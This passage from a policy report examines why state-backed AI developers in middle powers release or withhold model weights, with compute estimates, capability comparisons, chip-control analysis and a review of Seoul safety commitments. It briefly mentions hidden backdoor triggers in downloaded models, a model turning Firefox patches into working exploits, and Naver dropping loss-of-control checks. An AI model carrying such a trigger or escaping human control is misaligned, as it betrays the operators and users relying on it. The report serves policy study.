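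Releasing a model's weights can also help show that it was built domestically. Anyone with the weights can compare them with those of earlier models, and long stretches of nearly identical numbers would reveal copying. A government that has paid for a domestic model has reason to want this check, and South Korea's ministry praised bidders who promised open releases. But at least 23 of the 50 projects build on another developer's model and say so, and Chavez finds that these projects usually release their weights too. Another ten don't disclose how they built their models. Proof of origin therefore cannot be the main motive for most projects.

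Developers who adapt an open model under Apache 2.0 or Meta's Llama licences can keep the altered model private, because these licences only set conditions for distributing it. Inherited licences can therefore explain some of the restrictions in the table, but not the decision to publish.

Government support alone doesn't explain the difference either, because every project in the index has it, including the closed ones. Release depends on what the government wanted from the project. A research ministry that funds a university consortium usually wants public results, whereas a ministry that needs an assistant for its own staff has no particular reason to release it.

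Some governments hope that national models will help them keep AI researchers in the country. Chatham House gives the example of DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014 for around $500 million. A steady stream of British AI researchers moved to the United States after the sale. Researchers like to publish, so open releases may help a laboratory recruit. Nobody seems to have measured the effect, and salaries and access to chips probably matter more.

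#### Influence abroad

The Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, makes the most ambitious case for openness, arguing that it can be a source of diplomatic influence. It says that countries which contribute to shared software, datasets and tests can shape the standards that others adopt, and that governments with compatible systems can pool their purchasing power and avoid dependence on one supplier. Its examples include scikit-learn, a machine-learning toolkit that began in a French public research institute and has had more than 3.8 billion downloads. Automated systems probably account for many of those downloads, but the toolkit has still spread much further than any national language model.

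This is a good argument for publishing tools and data but a weaker one for publishing national models. The Tony Blair Institute advises governments against training language models from scratch, because the models would almost certainly fall behind the frontier within months, and recommends adapting existing open models instead. Ukraine, whose acting digital minister wrote the foreword to the institute's report, is adapting Google's Gemma.

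Governments that build on other countries' models most often choose Llama, Gemma, Mistral or Qwen, and only Mistral comes from a middle power. They want a good base model, so a weak one brings its country little influence, however open it is.

### Why sovereignty could favour secrecy

A state that pays for its own AI model may want to keep the weights secret, as states do with ciphers and submarine designs. Secrecy can also make the model harder to evade. If a tax office uses a public model to flag suspicious returns, a fraudster can download it and try thousands of altered returns until one gets through. With a private model, the fraudster has to experiment on the real system, where officials may notice.

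CNAS finds that most governments consider a model sovereign if they can run, modify and govern it at home without depending on a foreign company's interface or licence. A private copy of the weights meets that standard, so the definition doesn't determine whether a government releases them publicly. The Tony Blair Institute says openness also helps security, because defence agencies can inspect and retrain a model inside their own secure systems, but they could do this without the weights being public.

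Portugal released the weights, data and code of Amália, a model for European Portuguese, despite its sensitive planned uses. The government intends to use it in citizen services and to support naval decisions. The Next Web's *Portugal open-sources Amália, its first national AI model* attributes the choice partly to the government's wish to audit the model. Portugal could have done that without publishing it, but publication also allows scrutiny by outsiders, such as the readers who found test questions in Soofi's training data. It also lets an adversary practise on the model the navy plans to use.

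Governments have little to lose by releasing their models, which explains the releases better than any single benefit does. Few people would buy these models, and they add almost nothing to what is already public, so small gains in users, reputation or recruitment are enough to justify publishing them. Governments could become less willing to publish once their models become valuable.

### Closed models for government offices

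The three projects that Chavez counts as closed are in Brazil, Oman and Vietnam, and all serve public administration.

Brazil's SoberanIA is a Portuguese model, trained in Brazil, for uses such as answering citizens' questions and managing schools. It was closed at launch, but its developers released much of its training text. *Jabuticaba* describes their collection of about 139 billion tokens of Portuguese text, which is free to download and use commercially. The collection is less than 1% of the size of Apertus's training text, so it is not enough on its own to recreate a strong model. Other Brazilian institutions do publish their models. In October 2026 the Federal University of Goiás released Lumi, an open model with four billion parameters, according to Jornal 24 Horas' *Lumi* (2026).

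Oman launched Moein, also spelled Mueen, inside the government first and planned to offer it more widely later. The Oman Observer reports that the pilot version drew on more than 3,000 local datasets and that 60 government institutions took part. In May 2026 the ministry responsible was still introducing the model as a way to improve officials' productivity (Times of Oman's *Digital transition session focuses on role of AI model* (2026)).

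Vietnam's project belongs to Viettel, a military-owned industrial and telecoms group, which piloted an assistant for civil servants in Hưng Yên province. In May 2026 Viettel announced a much larger model with 120 billion parameters, built by further training Nvidia's open Nemotron. According to the People's Army Newspaper, the training data included administrative records, corporate operations and real conversations. Viettel does not appear to have published the weights, which would make this a clear case of a developer taking an open model and keeping its own version private.

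Training data may best explain why developers in Oman and Vietnam have withheld their weights. Language models can memorise passages from their training text, and someone with the weights can search for them for as long as they like. A ministry that contributed its files would have good reason to object to a release. None of the three developers seems to have kept its model closed because it was too capable, so these cases are weak evidence of what a government would do with a dangerous one.

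### Cohere opens up, and Japan has yet to decide

Cohere, Canada's main developer of language models, used to look like a counterexample. Former Google researchers founded the Toronto company in 2019 to sell AI to businesses and governments. It let people download some of its models, but their license, the *CC-BY-NC 4.0 License with Acceptable Use Addendum*, barred commercial use.

Cohere released Command A+, its most powerful model, under Apache 2.0 on 20 May 2026 (Cohere, 2026). VentureBeat reports that chief executive Aidan Gomez called it the company's first model under that licence. It has 218 billion parameters, 25 billion of them active, and runs on two Nvidia H100 chips. It scored 25% on Terminal-Bench Hard, up from 3% for an earlier Cohere model (The Decoder, *Cohere open-sources its strongest model yet*).

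Cohere loosened its terms weeks after Mistral began charging large companies for Medium 3.5. Mistral had growing sales to protect, while Cohere had struggled to keep pace with American laboratories and needed more people to try its models. Cohere can still earn money from its workplace software, hosted models and private installations. Open weights also help with government customers, many of which now favour them to avoid depending on one vendor, according to CNAS (2026).

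Cohere is becoming more closely tied to both Canada and Germany. In April it announced a partnership with Aleph Alpha, a German developer that also takes part in OpenEuroLLM. *Cohere's European push highlights the rise of AI's middle powers* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Schwarz Group, a large shareholder in Aleph Alpha, had committed $600 million. In September, Cohere and Aleph Alpha signed a merger agreement reportedly worth $20 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*). Regulators must still approve the merger. Cohere plans headquarters in both Toronto and Berlin.

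A consortium with Canadian government support may invest another $3 billion, according to ServerNews' *Cohere и Aleph Alpha договорились о слиянии* (2026). That would be about 15% of the reported value, which would not be enough to block a release unless the investors negotiated a veto.

Japan is the most important undecided case. It is one of the two largest investors in sovereign AI and is planning a large national model through its National Foundation Model Initiative. The backers include SoftBank, Sony and Honda, according to *Against Comparative Advantage*, an essay in favour of such projects. Japan does not appear to have announced whether it will publish the weights.

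Honda would gain little from paying for a model that its competitors could then download. But the essay suggests that a national laboratory could build a general model, and companies could add their own data to make specialised versions. The laboratory could then publish the general model while Honda kept the version trained on its factory data. The essay also calls for national laboratories to improve on the best open models, which would require them to publish their own.

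### What would make developers stop

*Against Comparative Advantage* predicts that financial pressure will eventually end most open releases. Frontier models now cost billions of dollars, and a developer that gives one away has trouble earning the money back. This pressure hardly affects Soofi S, which has no shareholders to repay and whose main training run cost about a million dollars. It would affect South Korea's planned $3.5 billion frontier project, which needs private investors. Mistral and Cohere show that a company can make its licence more or less permissive without giving up open weights altogether, but both companies' models are well behind the frontier, and a developer with one of the world's best models could charge much more for access.

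Military and industrial use will probably lead to more closed models. In 2026 CNAS added a shipbuilding model in South Korea, a financial model in Taiwan and a defence data platform in Ukraine to its index. Such projects depend on private data, and customers such as the Indian Navy may not want competitors or enemies to have what they produce. But a navy can adapt a public model in private, so the number of closed projects could rise without reducing releases of general-purpose weights.

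Dangerous capabilities have had the least influence on these decisions so far. No state-backed developer is known to have withheld a model because tests found it too dangerous. The clearest example of withholding comes from Meta, whose AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said the company's 2026 model Muse Spark was not suitable for open release in its current form. He confirmed that it had crossed Meta's "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological capabilities before safeguards were applied. Testing without safeguards is the right approach for this decision because people who download a model can remove its safeguards. Meta may also have wanted to sell access to Muse Spark, so its decision doesn't show that a company would withhold a model when safety and profit conflict.

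### If Meta and Alibaba stop publishing

*Against Comparative Advantage* reports that Alibaba has also released its latest Qwen models without weights. In January, Llama and Qwen accounted for 19 of the 36 cases in which a state project disclosed a base model. Governments can keep using the versions they have, but those will fall further behind each year. Maritaca AI, a Brazilian developer, asks what Brazil will do when Chinese companies stop publishing weights. Maritaca has an interest in the answer because it sells Brazilian models, but the question is serious for any country that only adapts other developers' models.

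For now, governments have other base models to choose from. Moonshot AI published Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026, and the Atlantic Council describes open release as Chinese policy. Nvidia supplies Nemotron to developers across Asia. TechNode Global reports that, besides Viettel, those developers include India's Gnani.ai and South Korea's Naver, which is using Nemotron's architecture and datasets to train its next model.

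Chinese open-weight models and Nvidia's Nemotron models both have limits as sources. A defence ministry may reject a Chinese model because the developer could have hidden a trigger that makes the model misbehave, and nobody has a reliable way to rule that out. Nvidia profits when more organisations run models on its chips, but it may not want Nemotron to undercut the closed models of its largest customers.

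A government that trusts neither source may decide to train its own model, as fear of a cutoff has already led others to do. If governments publish these models, other countries can build on them, as Chavez points out. Publishing could also give governments the influence it has so far failed to bring. When Llama and Qwen were both free, a good Korean or Emirati model was one of many, but if neither were free, the same model could become the standard base for dozens of countries.

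People disagree about whether governments should respond this way. The Tony Blair Institute advises adapting open models, which is cheaper but works only while someone else keeps publishing good ones. *Against Comparative Advantage* argues that countries can build strengths they lack. Its main example is POSCO, a South Korean steelmaker. The World Bank advised against South Korea's steel plans in 1969, but by 1981 it called POSCO the world's most efficient producer. The example is encouraging, but a steel mill can sell its output for decades, whereas a published model earns nothing directly and may be obsolete in a year.

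If Meta and Alibaba moved towards closed models, the best public weights would probably be less capable in the short run, especially if other Chinese companies followed, because few governments could replace a leading model quickly. But the move would also increase the number of teams that know how to train one. While fourteen state projects depended on Llama, Meta could have kept a dangerous successor from all of them by withholding it. If those states learn to train comparable models themselves, each will have to decide separately whether to withhold a dangerous one.

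## How far these models are from the frontier, and what a pause would change

No state-backed developer in a middle power appears to have trained a model that would force such a decision today. The Emirati K2 Horizon was trained with about a two-hundredth of the compute used in the largest training run on public record. Mistral Large 4 scores less than half as high as the leading American model on a broad index of ability. Both are weaker than Chinese models that anyone can download. If the United States and China stopped publishing weights, that gap would narrow, because their best public models would stop improving while the French, Emirati and Korean ones continued to improve.

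### Estimating training compute

Developers rarely state how much computation a training run took, but many publish two numbers from which anyone can estimate it. The usual rule is:

C = 6 × N × D

C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. When the model predicts a token, each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much work, or four more operations, for a total of six per active parameter for each token.

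K2 Horizon's flagship has 23.6 billion active parameters, and IFM pre-trained it on 15.1 trillion tokens. That stage took 6 × 23.6 billion × 15.1 trillion, or about 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. The long-document stage used another 1.9 trillion tokens, bringing the total to 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP. According to *K2-Horizon*, the final round of worked examples used another 330 billion tokens, which adds only 2%. SK Telecom reports training A.X K2, which has 33 billion active parameters, on 8.2 trillion tokens, so the same calculation gives about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

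Mistral has not published a token count for Large 4, so estimating its training compute from its size requires assuming one. *GLM-5 Scales Up* reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5, a Chinese open-weight model, on 28.5 trillion tokens. Training Large 4, which has 49 billion active parameters, on the same number of tokens would take 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP. The earlier estimate, based on Mistral's chips and training time, was 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which would imply 54 trillion tokens. That estimate is probably too high, because large clusters lose time to restarts and side experiments, but Mistral may also have used more text than Z.ai did.

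| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | Estimated compute (FLOP) | How many times larger Grok 4's run was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam-105B | 10.3 billion | 12 trillion | 7.4 × 10^23 | 670 |
| A.X K2 | 33 billion | 8.2 trillion | 1.6 × 10^24 | 310 |
| K2 Horizon | 23.6 billion | 17 trillion | 2.4 × 10^24 | 210 |
| Falcon 180B | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10^24 | 130 |
| Apertus 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 80 |
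| Mistral Large 4 | 49 billion | Undisclosed | 0.8 to 1.6 × 10^25 | 30 to 60 |

The rule does not cover reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many attempts at each task. It also leaves out the use of other models to generate synthetic training data, as well as failed runs and experiments, which Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, has to estimate from companies' accounts.

### The largest training runs

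The last column of the table uses Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI calls Grok 4's training run the largest known, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch does not appear to have published an estimate for any of the leading models of late 2026.

Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Seventeen months of growth at that rate after Grok 4 would bring the largest training run to about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, two thousand times the compute used for K2 Horizon.

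That could easily be too high, because developers have found other ways to improve their models. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out that Grok 4 was not much better than smaller models such as Claude Opus 4, for which Epoch AI gives a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The big companies have spent heavily on experiments to find better training methods before committing to long runs. A fair range for today's frontier is therefore 5 × 10^26 to 5 × 10^27 FLOP.

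Even the low end, 10^26 FLOP, is more than six times the training compute of any state-backed model in the table for which an estimate is possible. xAI's Grok-3 was the first model to exceed 10^26 FLOP, in February 2025, and Epoch AI projected that about thirty models would have done so by the start of 2027.

Training compute is a poor guide to which of two models is better. TII used more of it for Falcon 180B in 2023 than IFM used for K2 Horizon three years later. Large 4 is far stronger than OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, but took roughly as much compute. Developers now get much more from the same compute through better data, better designs and reinforcement learning, and they can copy many of these improvements from one another.

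### Comparing capability on one scale

Artificial Analysis often revises its Intelligence Index, and scores from different versions are not comparable. K2 Horizon scored 31 in Artificial Analysis' *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B*, which apparently uses an older version, and scores 18 on the current one. A.X K2 scored 35 in August and now scores 9. The two scores fell by such different proportions that no single factor could convert old scores into new ones.

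All the scores below are from version 5.0, as given in Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* and the company's separate page on open-weight models.

| Model | Country | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | United States | Closed | 65 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | Open | 46 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | China | Open | 33 |
| GLM-5.3 | China | Open | 32 |
| Inkling 2 Small | United States | Open | 31 |
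| Mistral Large 4 | France | Open | 26 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | China | Open | 20 |
| MiniMax-M3 | China | Open | 19 |
| K2 Horizon | United Arab Emirates | Open | 18 |
| A.X K2 | South Korea | Open | 9 |
| K-EXAONE 2.0 | South Korea | Open | 8 |
| Command A+ | Canada | Open | 6 |

Mistral is the only middle-power developer near the second rank of Chinese models. K2 Horizon scores slightly below Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B, which has a fourteenth as many parameters and fits on a single server chip. It also scores slightly below MiniMax-M3, the Chinese base model for Saudi Arabia's humain-m3. Humain may therefore have gotten a model about as capable as K2 Horizon, which IFM trained from scratch, by buying a Chinese model and adding Arabic, although nobody has published an index score for humain-m3.

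Sarvam's 105-billion-parameter model, Apertus and the Falcon models have no score on this version. Neither does Motif 3. Motif was twelve points ahead of A.X K2 on the August scale, so South Korea's best model is probably stronger than the table shows.

#### What the scores leave out

Artificial Analysis' index doesn't test how well a model handles Korean, Arabic or Hindi. The company reports multilingual ability separately, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The index's nine tests concentrate on office work, programming and science, and one of them, a set of 40 hard physics problems, makes up a tenth of the total. A.X K2's best subjects, Korean and mathematics, therefore count for little in its score.

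This is a serious omission for the programs' own purposes. A ministry that wants summaries of Korean court documents should test models on them, and might well find that A.X K2 is good enough. But the index is more relevant to the danger from open weights, because long programming and command-line tasks are much closer to what a cyberattack involves.

Part of the difference between models also comes from how much users are willing to spend. At its highest setting, Claude Fable 5.2 cost $26.54 per task on the index, compared with $3.68 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and $2.06 for Mistral Large 4. A patient attacker could run a weaker model on the same problem a dozen times, which would close some of the gap wherever a program can check the answer.

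### How many months behind

Time is a more useful measure of the gap for planning a response because it shows how long defenders have before a new ability becomes public. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. It bases the estimate on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The average gap on the index was eight points, similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

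Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reaches almost the same figure by a different method, using data from METR, a group that measures the longest tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. The best closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open models could, and the closed models' limit was doubling every 5.5 months. At that rate, the gap equals about 4.4 months of progress.

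The lag is longer in cybersecurity, at six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The lag may also be growing on the hardest work. In September, Mozilla found the best open model three points behind the closed leader on an earlier version of the Intelligence Index, and the gap is now nineteen points. Some of the increase comes from harder tests, and some from Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5.2 in November.

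These figures describe the best open-weight models, which are nearly always Chinese. Chinese companies built all twelve top entries in Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)*. Middle-power models are further behind. K2 Horizon came out in September 2026 and scores slightly lower than MiniMax-M3, which came out in June and was not China's best model even then. K2 Horizon was therefore more than three months behind the open frontier and probably more than seven months behind the closed one.

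### While China keeps publishing

As long as Chinese companies publish stronger models, a middle-power release adds little to what the public can already do. Someone looking for a model to misuse would choose Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 46 points, over Large 4, with 26.

The models already public are capable enough to cause harm. Software companies often publish the code for a security fix before the fix reaches users. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases of the browser. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 and needed only one click from the victim. Anyone could already do this with downloaded weights, without needing a French or Korean model of lower general ability.

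A weaker model can still add to what is publicly available if it has an unusual skill, such as Large 4's ability to reproduce known software flaws. Developers and governments should compare a new model with the best public one on each dangerous task, because a low average could hide one high score. IFM's code and training data also add something, because Moonshot AI has not released an equivalent record for Kimi.

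A ban on open-weight releases that applied only to middle powers would achieve almost nothing today, because attackers would still have Chinese models. It would also take away some useful models for Arabic, Korean and the languages of India.

### If the United States and China both stopped

If both countries agreed to stop publishing weights for models above some level of capability, and no one else joined them, the files already on people's computers would remain, including Kimi K3.1 Pro. Mistral, IFM and the Korean companies would have to overtake the last Chinese release before they could lead in open-weight models.

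This might not take them long. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 104 billion active parameters. If Moonshot trained it on as much text as Z.ai used for GLM-5, the training took about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, not much more than the higher estimate for Large 4. In three months, the 13,800 chips that Mistral has financed could do five times the computation estimated for Kimi K3.1 Pro. South Korea's planned 10,000 Vera Rubin chips could do three times that estimate, even if each were no faster than the B200 chips in the present contest. The main thing these developers lack is a method for getting 46 points instead of 26 from a similar amount of compute.

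They could also start from Kimi's weights. A developer that kept training the last Chinese model would start at the open frontier and could pass it within months. South Korea's contest forbids this to preserve independence, but Humain has already commissioned a model built that way, and a company under commercial pressure would have a strong reason to do the same.

If Chinese developers stopped releasing open-weight models, sovereign AI programs would slow in one respect, because the models available to them as teachers would become outdated. IFM used two Chinese models as teachers in the final round of training for K2 Horizon. A developer could try to collect answers from closed models instead, but American companies generally forbid customers to train rival models on those answers and can cut off customers who do.

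Once a middle-power model overtook the last Chinese open-weight model, each further release would directly increase what anyone could do. Whether a developer posts a model on Hugging Face hardly matters in 2026, but that decision would then determine the best model available to criminals. Few developers would be in that position, perhaps Mistral, IFM and one or two in South Korea. This would be easier to manage than today's situation, in which half a dozen Chinese companies compete to publish, but each remaining developer would have much more influence over the outcome.

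The effect of a pause would depend largely on whether the two large countries kept training in private. If they did, their closed models would stay ahead, and software companies could use them to find and repair flaws before anyone could use a public model to exploit them. If they also stopped training, that lead would shrink every year.

### How long it would take to reach a paused frontier

A rough calculation shows how fast. Let G be the compute gap between a developer and the frontier at the start of the pause. Let a be the yearly gain from algorithms, so that a = 3 means the developer needs a third as much compute each year for the same result. Let g be the yearly growth in the compute it uses. The time to close the gap, in years, is:

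t = ln G ÷ (ln a + ln g)

If the gap is 200-fold and algorithms alone provide a threefold gain each year, the developer catches up in about 4.8 years. If its compute also triples every year, the time halves to 2.4 years.

The table applies the formula to K2 Horizon and the higher estimate for Large 4, using both ends of the range for today's frontier. The last column assumes the developer's compute grows fivefold a year, the rate Epoch AI found for frontier developers.

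| Starting point | Assumed frontier (FLOP) | Gap | Algorithms only | Compute also grows threefold | Compute also grows fivefold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 30 | 3.1 years | 1.5 years | 1.3 years |
| K2 Horizon | 5 × 10^26 | 200 | 4.8 years | 2.4 years | 2.0 years |
| Mistral Large 4 | 5 × 10^27 | 300 | 5.2 years | 2.6 years | 2.1 years |
| K2 Horizon | 5 × 10^27 | 2,000 | 6.9 years | 3.5 years | 2.8 years |

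The threefold gain from algorithms is an assumption. Epoch AI reports that the cost of running a trained model of fixed ability has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the ability, but this is weak evidence of how much the compute needed for training has fallen.

The Chinese record suggests that followers can improve more than threefold a year. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in one year as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Yet it also reports that Chinese models have trailed American ones by only seven months on average since 2023, and never by more than fourteen. If having a tenth of the compute puts a developer seven months behind, compute and algorithms together must advance the frontier tenfold in seven months, or about fiftyfold in a year. Compute grows fivefold a year, so algorithms must supply the remaining tenfold gain. At that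 rate, a developer would close a 200-fold gap in 2.3 years without any new chips.

Copying probably explains a good part of that speed. Followers read the leaders' papers, hire their staff and train on their models' answers. During a pause the leaders would produce less for followers to copy, so the true figure may be closer to three than to ten.

The calculation also assumes that someone will pay for the training and that the developers start with equally good methods. The second assumption favors IFM and Mistral if American companies have better methods that they keep secret. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take about 420 million chip-hours on H200s at a third of their top speed. At $2 per chip-hour, the final run alone would cost around $840 million. Abu Dhabi could easily afford that, but a European research consortium could not.

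The least realistic part of the model is its assumption of smooth yearly growth. The compute used in the UAE's largest known training run fell between 2023 and 2026, even as the country ordered tens of thousands of chips. Its next run could be a hundred times larger if G42 and the government chose. When a rich state catches up depends more on one decision about who gets the chips than on a trend.

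### Who controls the chips

American companies design nearly all the chips that these programs use for training, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the most advanced ones. The United States can therefore deny a country new chips by refusing an export licence. For the UAE, it would have to change a rule that makes a licence unnecessary.

The US government also has influence over chips that a developer rents. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI. Much of this is available to rent. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced frontier developers together use less than half of the world's supply. A middle-power developer without a data centre can rent a large cluster, as TII did for Falcon 180B, but its American provider could cut off access within hours if Washington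 ordered it to.

The suspension of June 2026 took effect immediately because Anthropic ran its models on servers that it controlled. There seems to be no comparable way to shut off Nvidia chips in a country's own data centre, such as those in Bruyères-le-Châtel or Abu Dhabi. A cut-off would stop new deliveries, spare parts and official software updates, but the installed chips would keep running.

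The available computing power depends on how many chips had arrived. The last column below shows how long each group of chips would need to perform the 5 × 10^26 FLOP used to train Grok 4, if it ran at a third of its top speed and did no other work.

| Developer or owner | Chips | Status | Time to match Grok 4's run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One team in South Korea's contest | 1,000 B200 | Promised for late 2026 | 21 years |
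| Sarvam | 4,096 H100 | Subsidised access ended in March 2026 | 12 years |
| Mistral | 13,800 GB300 | Financed | 17 months |
| Humain | 18,000 GB300 | Announced as a first delivery | 13 months |
| G42 | 35,000 GB300 | Authorised by the United States in 2025 | 7 months |

If the United States stopped chip shipments tomorrow, South Korea's contest teams and India's developers would remain far below the frontier. The Gulf companies and Mistral, if their orders had already arrived, could each still train one model on the scale of the largest known run within a year and a half. They would have to divert chips from paying customers, and no developer in either Gulf state has yet completed a run even a tenth that size.

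A cut-off would also do less harm during a pause. A country with a fixed stock of chips falls further behind every month while the frontier advances, but if the frontier stood still, the chips would keep their value and better algorithms would make them more productive. If a tenth of Mistral's chips failed each year and could not be replaced, it would have 73% of them left after three years. Threefold yearly gains from algorithms would make each remaining chip 27 times as useful, so the cluster could do what would take about twenty such clusters today.

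Smuggling would weaken a cut-off further. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* describes trade records consistent with more than $3 billion of chips reaching China illegally through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Amazon's data centre for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, cost about $35 billion for the equivalent of 700,000 H100s. At the same cost per chip, $3 billion would buy the equivalent of about 60,000 H100s, nearly twice the computing power of Mistral's 13,800 GB300s. A middle power would find it harder than China to hide purchases of that size, since it has fewer companies to spread them across, but it would need far fewer chips to make a difference.

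China could not quickly replace American suppliers. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Chinese developers are short of chips, so Beijing could supply a foreign program only by taking chips from them. Beijing would have even less reason to do so if it had joined the pause.

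## What these states and developers have already agreed to

Some of these developers have promised to limit themselves. They made their most specific promises at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Six of the sixteen are based in middle powers: Cohere in Canada, G42 and TII in the UAE, Mistral in France, and Naver and Samsung Electronics in South Korea.

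### The promise made in Seoul

Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024), each company agreed to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless the company could reduce them. It would explain how it chose the thresholds, check how close its models were to them, and decide in advance what to do if a model reached one. If nothing could bring the risk below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model at all. Each company also promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

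The clause about not developing or deploying a model is the closest these developers have come to accepting a ceiling on capability. But each company sets its own ceiling, and the text doesn't provide for inspections. The clause also covers only frontier models, which the text defines as those that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Mistral Large 4 is far enough behind those that Mistral could fairly argue the clause doesn't apply to it.

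The text does not forbid companies from publishing weights. It calls for companies to protect unreleased weights from theft, and leaves them to decide whether to release those weights. A strict reading would still rule out some releases, because publishing weights counts as deploying a model, and a developer cannot keep its safeguards in place on other people's computers.

The companies also agreed that their thresholds should align with international agreements their home governments have joined. If France joined a restraint agreement, Mistral would already have promised to align its thresholds with it.

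### Who published a framework

Mistral has published no thresholds. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which graded nine developers on evidence up to 3 June 2026, ranked Mistral last and found that it had signed the Seoul commitments but had not published a framework sixteen months after the deadline. The institute campaigns for limits on AI, so its low opinion of Mistral's leadership deserves some caution, but readers can check for themselves whether Mistral has published a framework.

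TII had not published one either by December 2025, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The table below combines that list with the comparison in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

| Company | Framework | Capability thresholds | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | February 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
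| Naver | June 2024, replaced July 2026 | No | Yes, in the 2024 version | No |
| Cohere | February 2025 | No | No | No |
| Samsung | Covers AI on devices only | – | – | – |
| Mistral | None found by June 2026 | – | – | – |
| TII | None found by December 2025 | – | – | – |

Four more companies joined the commitments after the summit, bringing the total to twenty. Of the six that METR lists as having published no safety framework, five release open-weight models: Mistral, TII, and the Chinese companies 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu, now called Z.ai. Most safeguards in the published frameworks depend on hosting the model, so an open-weight developer that set a serious threshold might have to stop releasing weights once its models reached it. Such a developer therefore has more to lose from the commitment than a closed one. However, Meta and Cohere published both weights and frameworks, and some of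 the companies without a framework may have had too few staff to write one.

#### G42's rule on open release

Only G42's framework comes close to what the Seoul text describes. G42 worked on it with METR and SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, and published it on 6 February 2025, days before the deadline. The framework sets thresholds for biological threats and offensive cybersecurity. The National's *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches new AI safety framework* (2025) reports that the company also appointed a board to oversee the framework, led by G42's chief responsible AI officer, Andrew Jackson.

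G42, a state-linked company, has a framework with four security levels. It mentions open-source release only at the lowest level, for models with no significant security risks, and calls for access controls from the second level up. G42 has in effect imposed a limited release ban on itself.

The ban does not clearly cover models that G42 helps release but does not build. G42 helped MBZUAI release K2 Think seven months later, but is not known to have published a security level for it. MBZUAI never signed the Seoul commitments, and it tested K2 Horizon without setting a score that would have stopped the release. G42 also promised annual transparency reports, which would be the natural place to explain how the framework applies to models like K2 Think.

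#### Cohere's low score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic came first with 34%, the median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. A company that matched the best of its peers on each criterion would have reached 51%, so the low scores partly reflect demanding criteria. The scores measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do.

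Cohere's framework covers malware, child sexual exploitation, discrimination and insecure code. These are reasonable concerns for a company that sells software to banks, but the framework doesn't specify a level of capability at which Cohere would keep a model private. It therefore gave Cohere no particular reason to hesitate before releasing Command A+ in May 2026.

#### How Naver's framework changed

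Naver published its first framework in June 2024, weeks after the summit, and described it in a press release as part of building a secure "sovereign AI ecosystem" (Naver, 2024). The framework addressed the misuse of AI, including for biochemical weapons, and the loss of human control, which it defined as the severe disempowerment of the human species. Naver would check its most capable systems for signs of loss of control every three months, or sooner if their performance rose sixfold. It could use computing power to measure performance.

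For misuse, Naver (2024) sorted systems by whether they served a general or a special purpose and by how much they needed safeguards. Where the need was high, Naver would deploy a general-purpose system only after adding the safeguards, and would not deploy a special-purpose system.

Naver's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (July 2026) replaced this with a system for reviewing services such as search and shopping assistants. The system covers harm to life and physical safety, economic harm, and unjust discrimination. It has no category for loss of control, no quarterly check and no "do not deploy" result. The riskiest services get an impact assessment before launch and further evaluations afterwards. Naver also evaluates whether a service meets its safety standards, so it could presumably still stop a launch, but the framework does not define the grounds for doing so.

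Naver says it adopted the new approach because it now combines its own and other companies' models in many services, which can create risks that tests of a single model miss. This makes sense for a company whose main business is its services. Edaily reports that Naver used the new process to review AI Tab, a service it unveiled in June, from design to launch. Naver's explanation does not cover why it dropped the checks for loss of control. The Seoul text allows companies to change their approach but asks them to explain their reasons publicly.

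### Most of today's developers never signed

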